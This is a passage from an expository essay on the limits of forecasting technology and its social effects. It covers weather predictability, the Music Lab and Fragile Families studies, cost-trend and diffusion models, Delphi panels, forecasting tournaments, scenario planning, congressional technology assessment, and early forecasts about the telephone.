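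The limit on weather forecasting is less certain than the popular figure of two weeks suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim also cite more recent estimates. One study found that cutting today's starting errors by 90% would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In detailed simulations that began from almost identical states, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random error, preserves some skill for up to about 23 days.

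Vonich and Hakim then tried to go further with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that had learned to forecast from records of past weather. They ran the model from the standard estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given hour in 2020, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting values slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times. Over 732 starting times, adjustments based on two weeks of weather cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of those times, they used 32 days of weather instead. These forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days, by a common standard for large-scale pressure patterns, and some detectable skill for 33 days.

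Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to tune the starting values. A hindcast in the strict sense uses only data from before the period it forecasts. When they tuned with two weeks of weather, errors after the fourteenth day grew at about the rate seen early in an ordinary forecast and caught up with those of the untuned forecasts near day 30. That is roughly what one would expect if the tuning had only given the model information about the first two weeks. The adjustments also compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When the same starting values were used in a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on the fourth day. Vonich and Hakim have shown that some starting states allow GraphCast to follow the real weather for about a month, but they do not claim that anyone could find those states in time to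 use them.

Another reason to be careful with machine-learning weather models is that they can understate how fast small errors grow. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the starting conditions of several weather models. The smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in models that solve the equations of physics, but slowly in the machine-learning models. The researchers attribute the slow growth to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They checked this explanation with four versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the weather by different intervals. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its small errors grew slowly. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew almost as they do in a physics-based model, but useful forecasts lasted only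 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compared four other machine-learning models and likewise found that they forecast well but poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

Slow error growth inside a machine-learning model is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. This applies to GraphCast too, since Vonich and Hakim ran it on a grid too coarse to represent smaller weather systems. The same finding also gives some grounds for optimism. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think these models forecast well because they learn how small motions usually affect large ones, without having to follow each small motion and its errors. They call for theorists to re-examine predictability. Good evidence supports some limit on day-by-day weather forecasts, but nobody has settled whether it lies at two weeks, three, or later.

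Nobody has measured anything like a doubling time for the effects of technologies. A small difference at the start, such as which of two rival designs reaches the shops first, may or may not grow. To find out, researchers would need to watch the same society start over several times.

### Eight histories of the same songs

MacIntyre's example of pure contingency was the death of William III, whose horse stumbled on a molehill. Such stories cannot show how much chance matters, because history happens only once. To get round this, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a small market and ran it eight times. They reported the results in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), and the project became known as Music Lab.

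They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen. They randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where participants could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

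The hits differed from world to world. The song "Lockdown", by 52metro, came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. As a baseline, the researchers split the independent participants at random into two groups. Each song's share of downloads differed less between these groups than between two worlds where people could see each other's choices. In a second round, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen. This made the social signal stronger, and the results became more unequal and less predictable.

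Of the three social studies considered here, this one comes closest to demonstrating a limit in principle. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the population of listeners, but not who would arrive first, would have had to make the same forecast for all eight worlds. Since the worlds turned out differently, that forecast must have been wrong in most of them, and better music theory could not have helped. But the limit applies only to forecasts made before the market opened. Anyone who watched the first few hundred downloads in one world would have had a better idea of how it would end. It is also hard to say how far the result applies to products that people need, since quality may matter more for those than for songs by unknown bands.

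### Families and societies

A second team led by Salganik asked how well researchers could predict the lives of individual children. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) describes a contest based on the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The 160 teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the main carer was laid off, and whether the carer took part in job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions for others.

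The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from always predicting the average)

so a perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the average scores 0. The best predictions reached about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the errors are squared, even these scores flatter the forecasters. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. The organisers also had a stricter baseline, a simple regression that used only four variables chosen by an expert, such as the mother's education and an earlier measurement of the outcome. The best machine-learning entries did only slightly better than that.

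This result is weaker evidence for a limit in principle than the Music Lab result. The teams had about three times as many variables as families, which makes it hard to tell real patterns from accidental ones. The data also left out things that might matter, such as a supportive teacher or a neighbour's help with homework. The organisers found that the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the prediction method. That suggests the information was missing and cleverer analysis of the same data would not have helped much. Some of the missing information did not exist when the child was nine, because the events that shaped the next six years had not happened yet. Other missing information might be obtainable, but the contest could not separate the two kinds.

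Igor Grossmann and many collaborators tested forecasts about whole societies in *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023). They gave social scientists past monthly data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias in the United States. In the first round, 86 teams submitted 359 month-by-month forecasts for the year starting in May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second round with newer data. The researchers compared the forecasts with three simple rules: the historical average, random movement from the latest value, and a straight line drawn through past data. On average, the scientists did no better than these rules or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

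Grossmann and his colleagues' findings are mainly evidence about the state of social science. A theory that predicts no better than a straight line may just be a poor theory, and someone might still find a better one. Teams did better when they had expertise in the particular subject, came from several disciplines, and used simple models based on past data, which suggests that forecasts can improve. The period was also unusually hard to forecast because it was the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, for which earlier data were little help.

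### Forecasts that people act on

Some reflexive forecasts come true because people act on them. In a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Robert Merton described a sound bank ruined by a rumour. A bank lends out most of the money that people deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If enough depositors believe a forecast that it will fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and it fails. A milder example from technology is the 1965 forecast by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip would keep rising at a steady rate. It stayed accurate for so long partly because companies planned their research to keep up with it.

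Other forecasts fail because people respond to them. McDonough argues that Marx's prediction of revolution failed this way, because employers could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and remove some of them. Merton had attributed the failure to workers organising in response to the prediction. Both explanations are plausible but not easy to test.

It may seem that no public forecast of human behaviour could ever be reliable, but the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed otherwise in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction. Suppose that 6,000 drivers would cross a bridge on a holiday morning if nobody made a forecast, and that each two cars in the published forecast persuade one driver to stay away. If the radio station forecasts *p* cars, the number that come is

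6,000 − 0.5*p*

A forecast of 6,000 cars is badly wrong because only 3,000 come in response, but a forecast of 4,000 turns out to be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one accurate forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed bounds and people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

When people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. If the police announce that burglars will visit a warehouse tonight, the burglars stay away, but if the police announce that the warehouse is safe, the burglars come, so the police can be right only if they keep the forecast to themselves. The bank has the opposite problem, because "it will fail" and "it will survive" would both come true if enough depositors believed them. Even a perfect theory of how depositors react would not be enough for a forecaster to know which of the two they will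 come to believe.

These are limits in principle on what someone can forecast in public, and the bank example shows that secrecy doesn't always remove them. In practice, ignorance is usually the larger problem, because forecasters seldom know how people will react as precisely as in the bridge example. Opponents also have reason to hide their plans. MacIntyre described a 1968 simulation of the Vietnam War that relied on official American figures, some of which the military had falsified. The Tet offensive then contradicted its predictions. The simulation's designers hoped to include the missing factors next time, but MacIntyre thought this hopeless because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter in such a war.

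The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that reactions to forecasts were one example of a broader source of unpredictability. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), he argued that many human events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves helps to make the events what they are. People who use a new device may come to see themselves as its customers, its victims or a political movement, and this affects what they do next. A forecaster who counts users and hours of use could miss such a change.

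### Why climate is easier than weather

Forecasters can predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Lorenz's limit applies to the sequence of weather that follows from a particular starting state. Climate is the average and range of weather over decades, and it depends mainly on conditions such as sunlight, the oceans and the gases in the air. An error in today's measurements soon ruins a forecast of individual storms, but it has little effect on a forecast of how many storms there will be in thirty years. Climate scientists can therefore forecast how much the world will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Whether people will emit enough to double it is a question about society, so Popper's argument applies.

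Averages are also easier to predict when they combine many separate events. No one can reliably predict a single coin toss, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will almost always fall between 49% and 51%. Insurers use the same principle to forecast how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones.

The principle fails when the events influence one another or share a cause. If 10,000 people each make a choice as uncertain as a coin toss, and their choices are independent, the typical error in a forecast of the share choosing one option is half a percentage point. If any two of their choices have a correlation of just 0.01, too small to notice in everyday life, the error rises to about five points, and adding more people barely reduces it.

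This explains a puzzling feature of Music Lab. A song's share of downloads combined the choices of many listeners but was still hard to predict, because later listeners followed earlier ones. The inequality between songs was much more regular. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, even though the most popular songs differed from world to world. Similarly, if customers in a market copy one another, an economist may be able to predict that a few products will dominate long before anyone can predict which ones.

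Aggregates are no easier to forecast when the conditions behind them change for everyone at once, because averaging over millions of people cancels out chance events in individual lives but not a shock they all share. Grossmann's study looked at national averages, and the pandemic reached the whole country in the same few months.

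## How are the effects of technologies forecast?

Forecasters use different methods for different stages between a technology's capability and its effects. Engineers and economists extend past trends to forecast what a technology will cost, and marketing researchers fit curves to sales data to forecast how many people will adopt it. To forecast what happens after adoption, people mostly ask experts, write scenarios or commission a technology assessment.

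### Extending a trend in cost

The simplest method is to assume that a past trend will continue. It needs only a record of cost or performance over several years, measured in the same unit throughout. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen unusually far. A watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Since 1980 the cost has fallen by about 10% a year on average. Forecasters often call this kind of steady percentage fall Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's forecast for computer chips.

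In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright related cost to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If that share is *s*, then

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *s*)^*n*

Suppose that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20%. If a manufacturer's cumulative output grows from 1,000 units to 8,000, it has doubled three times, so the unit cost falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of what it was. The next three doublings require 56,000 more units, so the cost falls ever more slowly unless production keeps growing.

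If cumulative output doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 10.6% a year. Wright's law and Moore's law then give identical forecasts, and past data cannot show which is correct. In the tests reported in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

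The difference matters for a conditional forecast, such as whether a technology's cost would fall if a government subsidised it so that factories made twice as many units. Under Wright's law the extra production would lower the cost, but if cost depends only on time, the subsidy would have no effect on it. A good fit to past data does not show which is right, because cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may have caused some of the growth in output.

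### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far anyone can trust such trends. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk, in which each year's change combines a steady trend and an unpredictable shock:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is the shock, whose typical size is *K*. In this model the cost does not return to its old trend line after a bad year. The next year starts from wherever the shock left it. The best forecast therefore starts from today's cost and continues at the average past rate. Its expected squared error is

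*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *τ* is the forecast horizon in years and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term *τ* comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that hardly matters next year but grows with every further year. For a forecast ten years ahead, 33 yearly changes give 10 + 3 = 13 in the brackets, while five give 10 + 20 = 30, which makes the typical error about one and a half times as large. Even an endless record could not bring the figure below 10.

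Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. For each year with enough data, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because deviations from the trend tended to persist from one year to the next. They added one parameter to account for this and chose its value to match the errors. That partly explains why the adjusted formula fits closely, although a single value worked well at nearly every horizon.

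With this correction, Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels (a trend of −0.10 a year, shocks of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes) give the following forecasts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt.

| Year | Median forecast | Range with about 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

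The top of the forecast range is less than twice the bottom after one year and about 60 times the bottom after 17 years. The forecast is still useful that far ahead, since it gives only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The same method can forecast when one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a rival to solar panels costs a third as much, with no trend in its cost and independent shocks of the same size as solar's. The two trend lines cross after 11 years, but the chance that solar is cheaper by then is 50%, and it rises to only about 71% after 20 years.

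The hindcast has some weaknesses as a guide to new technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the period could not have known which ones to leave out. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals or metals. There was also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. The units were not fully comparable over time, because a television set made in 1970 is better than one made in 1950. Still, few other technology forecasting methods have error bars that have been checked on this scale.

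### From cost to adoption

A cheap product can still sell badly, so forecasters need another method to predict how many people will adopt it. They usually assume that diffusion follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, and then a levelling off as the market fills. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

number of adopters = *L* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the ceiling (the number who will ever adopt), *a* is the initial growth rate, and *t*₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

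In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a version that separates two reasons for buying. Some people adopt a product on their own initiative or because of advertising, while others copy people who already have it. If *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

where *p* measures independent adoption and *q* measures imitation. With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.4 a year, for example, new sales peak after about six years, when 46% of the eventual adopters have bought the product. If *p* is zero, the equation becomes the logistic. Bass first tested his model on 11 consumer durables, as *Network-Based Marketing* recounts, and it is still the most famous model of its kind.

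According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), forecasts of the peak in sales and the point of saturation matter most for strategy, but early data contain very little information about where adoption will level off. For example, two products could each be in 0.1% of households today, with the same initial growth rate of 0.5 a year, even if one will eventually reach 20% of households and the other 80%.

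| Years from now | Ownership if the ceiling is 20% | Ownership if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 19.8% | 77.2% |

After six years, ownership has grown almost twentyfold, but it differs between the two products by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary errors in the sales figures could hide that gap. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, and a slightly lower rate for the second product would remove the gap. The ceiling affects growth only once a good part of the market has filled, so the data show it clearly only after much of the forecast growth has happened.

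Two studies of home solar panels illustrate the difference between forecasting from early and late data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model to the early stage of adoption and used it to forecast later quarters. The forecasts missed by 47% on average, because the S-shape had not yet appeared. A model of how individual households decide when to buy missed by only 16%. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) used data from a market that was nearly full, so there was little growth left to forecast. Its logistic curve fitted very well and put the ceiling just 6% above the 112,086 existing installations.

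Early in diffusion, forecasters have to get the ceiling from something other than the sales data. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) fixed it in advance at the size of the whole car fleet, an assumption that may well be correct. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) lists the usual ways to forecast before a product is launched: asking managers for their opinion, borrowing figures from similar products, or using Bayesian methods, which represent the uncertainty about *p*, *q* and the ceiling explicitly. A range that reflects the uncertainty about the ceiling is better than a single guess, but it may be so wide that it hardly narrows the forecast.

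Diffusion curves also count adopters without describing how they use the product, and an impact forecast usually depends on that use. The original Bass model assumes that nobody gives the product up, and it treats a household that drives its new car every day the same as one that leaves it in the garage.

### Asking experts in rounds

A forecaster who has no data to extend can instead ask people who know the subject. A committee is the traditional way to do this, but its members may defer to a persuasive speaker, follow the majority, or refuse to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to avoid these problems. Experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting, and before each new round the organisers show them a summary of the group's answers.

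Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe a large early use of the method, with forecasts up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 35 of these worked at RAND. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs worked like this:

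1. Panel members listed inventions that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers condensed the replies into 49 items.
2. For each item, members gave the probability that someone would achieve it in each of several periods. From these figures the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave it an even chance, and then found the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers.
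3. Ten items already showed reasonable agreement, so the organisers announced the result and invited objections. They chose 17 of the others for further study, reworded some, and asked members with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves.
4. The organisers repeated this with the items that were still in dispute.

One item was the control of hereditary defects through molecular engineering. In the second round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033, with a median of 1993. In the third, that range was about half as wide, from 1989 to 2015, with a median of 2000.

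Such convergence does not necessarily mean that the group was getting closer to the truth, and Gordon and Helmer did not claim that it did. They thought clearer wording might explain the narrower range, and the panel's membership had also changed between rounds. Although anonymity protects experts from a domineering colleague, they may still move towards the group's median just because they have seen it, as Music Lab's listeners followed earlier listeners.

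Many of the questions were also too vague to score. Half the panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" by 1975, but the item did not specify how reliable, or how many days ahead. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable, and they accepted that such a study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. They defended it by comparing it with the casual guesses that governments already use to plan decades ahead.

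*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments from 1968 in which RAND tested the procedure by asking groups to estimate facts that the organisers could look up. Anonymous rounds with feedback more often than not made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. These results support Delphi as a way of pooling what people already know, but a panel asked in 1964 about 2010 would also need knowledge that nobody had yet.

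Organisers of a Delphi study can ask about anything, which is a great advantage of the method. The 1964 panels considered the downstream effects of inventions as well as the inventions themselves, including the possibility that automation could cause serious social upheaval. RAND later counted hundreds of published Delphi studies on a wide range of topics, but that count does not show that their forecasts of downstream effects came true.

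### Forecasting tournaments

Unlike the 1964 study, a forecasting tournament uses questions that can be scored. The organisers word each question so that its answer will be clear by a fixed date, such as whether a named country will hold an election before 1 June. Participants give probabilities and revise them as news arrives, and the organisers compute Brier scores once the outcome is known. With hundreds of questions and thousands of participants, researchers can also randomly assign people to different conditions to find out what improves forecasts.

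The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, invited several teams of researchers to compete to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, won clearly. It recruited thousands of volunteers and tested three ways of improving their forecasts: training, teamwork and better methods of combining individual forecasts.

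The training took less than an hour. It taught people to begin with how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases. To forecast whether a president will lose office this year, for example, they would first look up how often presidents in comparable countries lose office in a given year. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, over four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained ones, which is a modest gain but a large one for such short training.

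The project also randomly assigned some forecasters to teams whose members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that teams in the first year were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Unlike typical committees, these teams worked online, received regular scores and had strong reasons to care about accuracy, so their success does not necessarily contradict Delphi's premise that experts should be kept apart. The project then grouped its best performers, and these "superforecasters" mostly stayed ahead in later years, which they could not have done by luck alone.

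Aggregation helps because the average of several differing forecasts gets a better Brier score than the forecasters get on average. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while a combined forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If it does not happen, their scores average 0.585 and the combined forecast scores 0.5625. The combined forecast is better by 0.0225 either way. It may still do worse than the better of the two forecasters, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

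The project improved on simple averages by giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the combined probability away from 50%. One formula for this is

*P* = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

With *a* = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. The adjustment makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. If ten forecasters each have a separate reason to say 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any one forecaster. The adjustment makes the combined forecast overconfident if all ten are relying on the same newspaper article.

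Nearly all the questions closed within a year, so these results are good evidence about forecasts made a few months ahead, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of effects that take decades. Training and scoring work partly through practice, and a person who makes twenty-year forecasts gets very little feedback in a lifetime. Tournament organizers can ask how many electric cars a country will register next year, and the answer is a useful check on a diffusion curve. It is much harder to write a question, answerable by a fixed date, about whether those cars have changed the way people live.

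### Writing scenarios

Scenario planning is meant for cases where people do not trust any single forecast. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, popularised it in the 1950s and 1960s by describing ways a nuclear war might begin, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell later made it famous in business.

Planners usually start from a decision. For example, an electricity company may have to decide how many cables to lay for electric cars over the next twenty years. Its planners list everything that could affect demand and separate what is already settled from what is still uncertain. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, called the settled matters "predetermined elements". He compared them to monsoon rain in the upper Ganges, from which people downstream can tell that a flood will reach them in a few days.

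The planners then choose the two uncertainties that matter most. Here they might be whether electric cars become cheap quickly or slowly, and whether drivers charge them at home or at public stations. Combining these outcomes gives four scenarios. For each one, the planners describe how it could come about, test the company's plan against it, and choose early signs to watch for. They often give no probabilities, since the aim is to find a plan that would work tolerably in all four. Robust decision making, a later method, similarly uses a computer to test plans against thousands of cases.

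Shell's history is the usual evidence that scenario planning works. In a 1985 article, Wack recalled that his team had warned managers in 1972 that oil-producing countries had good reason to limit production, which would make prices jump. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had already thought about how they would respond. But this is one success, recounted by the man who led the work, and companies have had less reason to write about scenarios that turned out to be useless. Nobody can know how Shell would have fared without the scenarios.

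Scenarios can also mislead by being vivid. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more probable than a break in relations for any reason. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. Four detailed scenarios may therefore cover much less of what could happen than they seem to.

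Without probabilities, nobody can score a scenario either. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, proposes judging a long-term forecast by how well it helps people distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. This is a reasonable aim, and Wack's predetermined elements serve it well. But it is hard to check whether a forecast has achieved it, because uncertainty that looks genuine today may turn out to have been avoidable, as it was for anyone who wrote about Antarctic ozone in 1984 without having heard of Sato's reaction.

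### The Office of Technology Assessment

Of these methods, only technology assessment aims to cover the whole chain from a technology to its effects on society. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and required it by law to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Over more than two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

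An assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment began with a request, usually from the chair of a congressional committee. Staff checked that they could answer the question and that both parties were interested, then sent a proposal to a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. If the board approved, the office appointed a project team and an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The team collected data, visited sites, held workshops, and hired contractors for particular analyses. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. According to the office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the office sought a wide range of views on the panel and did not try to bring its members to a consensus. Outside experts then reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release.

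In a 1994 speech, Peter Blair, an assistant director of the office, said a typical assessment took 18 to 24 months, had direct costs of about $500,000, and might have as many as a hundred reviewers. The report set out options and their likely consequences but seldom recommended one. Blair thought it pointless to look for consensus, because if the experts had agreed, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study. He also said two decades of experience had shown that nobody could reduce technology assessment to a formula.

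That flexibility let the office draw on whichever sciences a question required, which is useful when the knowledge is scattered. It also makes the method almost impossible to test. Farmer and Lafond could apply one rule to 53 technologies and count the errors, but an assessment depends on who is on the team and the panel. A report that lists several options with their consequences also does not give a single forecast that could later be checked.

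Critics also complained that the reports, though thorough, were slow. Some arrived after Congress had made its decision. Some Republicans thought the office was biased, especially after it published a sceptical study of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, although reviewers chosen by the office's director commended that study. A report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that the office had failed to identify social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, and had not explained when one technology might set off a cascade of further changes. The National Academies panel had warned about such effects in 1969.

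In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to shrink the government cut off the office's funding, arguing that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so new funding would be enough to revive it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final budget included no money for the office.

Since 2002 Congress has relied instead on its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which set up a science and technology office in 2019. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some still under way, on subjects from cloud seeding to the environmental and human effects of generative AI. GAO has also begun to publish short papers on emerging technologies. Its April 2026 paper covers brain implants, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with orbital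 debris.

This work is less secure than the old office's was. In 2025 the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* warned that a proposed budget cut could end GAO's technology assessments. Congress instead kept GAO's main appropriation unchanged for 2026, but the agency's workforce is shrinking as costs rise. A draft bill, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would establish GAO's science and technology office in law and authorise $13.4 million a year for it. It would also require the office to scan for important trends without waiting for a request, which could help with effects that no committee chair has thought to ask about.

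### After people have bought it

A forecaster can combine several of these methods to estimate the effects of electric cars. Wright's law, which has a known record of error, can be used to forecast what batteries will cost. A logistic curve turns this into a number of cars on the road, if the forecaster can defend a ceiling on adoption. Multiplying that number by the distance people drive gives the petrol they will no longer burn. An air-quality model can then estimate the change in ozone, because chemists now know the reactions. The distance is probably the least reliable figure, since people may drive more when each journey costs less.

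Beyond that, forecasters have much less to go on. Cheaper journeys might encourage people to live farther from work, or empty filling stations might hasten the decline of small towns. Economists model such changes, including AI's effects on growth and wages, but their results depend heavily on assumptions about how people and firms will respond. Most forecasts of downstream effects come from expert panels, sets of scenarios, or assessments that draw on both.

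The best-tested methods forecast only cost and adoption, because companies and governments record costs and sales every year, in much the same form for every technology. Researchers can therefore pool thousands of these forecasts and measure the errors. Effects such as smog, suburbs and a thinner ozone layer have no common unit, and each happened only once. Researchers can score old forecasts of such effects one at a time, but they can't put an error bar on a new forecast the way Farmer and Lafond did for the price of solar panels.

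## How accurate have past forecasts of technology and its effects been?

Researchers have counted how many forecasts in several old collections came true. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, George Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions of the effects of new technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves.

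Most of the later studies cover only whether a technology appeared, which is easier to check than what it changed. There is therefore much better evidence on the accuracy of capability forecasts than of impact forecasts.

### What people expected of the telephone

In the 1970s Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people between 1876 and the Second World War had expected the telephone to affect society. Some of their forecasts were very accurate. In 1878, when most telephones still worked in pairs on private lines, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires would connect homes, shops and factories to a central office, which could link any two of them. He expected that cables would later join the offices of different cities. Bell reasoned by analogy with the pipes that already carried gas and water to houses across a city.

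William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain had less need of the telephone than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. Messengers were cheap, and Britain did adopt the telephone more slowly. But Preece treated the telephone as a replacement for an existing service, when it also let people hold a conversation, which they couldn't do by sending notes. The Post Office also ran the telegraph, so he may have had what Merton called an interest in not looking further.

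Many people expected the telephone to bring concerts, sermons and news into the home, and a company in Budapest began selling such a service in 1893. Radio later did the same job without a wire to every listener. Forecasters in the 1880s could hardly have allowed for radio, because nobody had invented it yet.

Enthusiasts also predicted, correctly, that the telephone would make farm families less isolated. Some expected it to keep young people on the farm, but people kept leaving as machines replaced farm labour and cities offered better wages. The telephone may have persuaded a few to stay, but nobody can tell how many.

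Forecasts of the telephone's effect on cities are even harder to score, because a forecaster who predicted crowding and one who predicted dispersal could both have claimed success. The telephone let managers work in a tall building downtown, away from the factory, without sending a messenger for every order. It also let firms and households move to the edge of town, as H. G. Wells foresaw in 1901.

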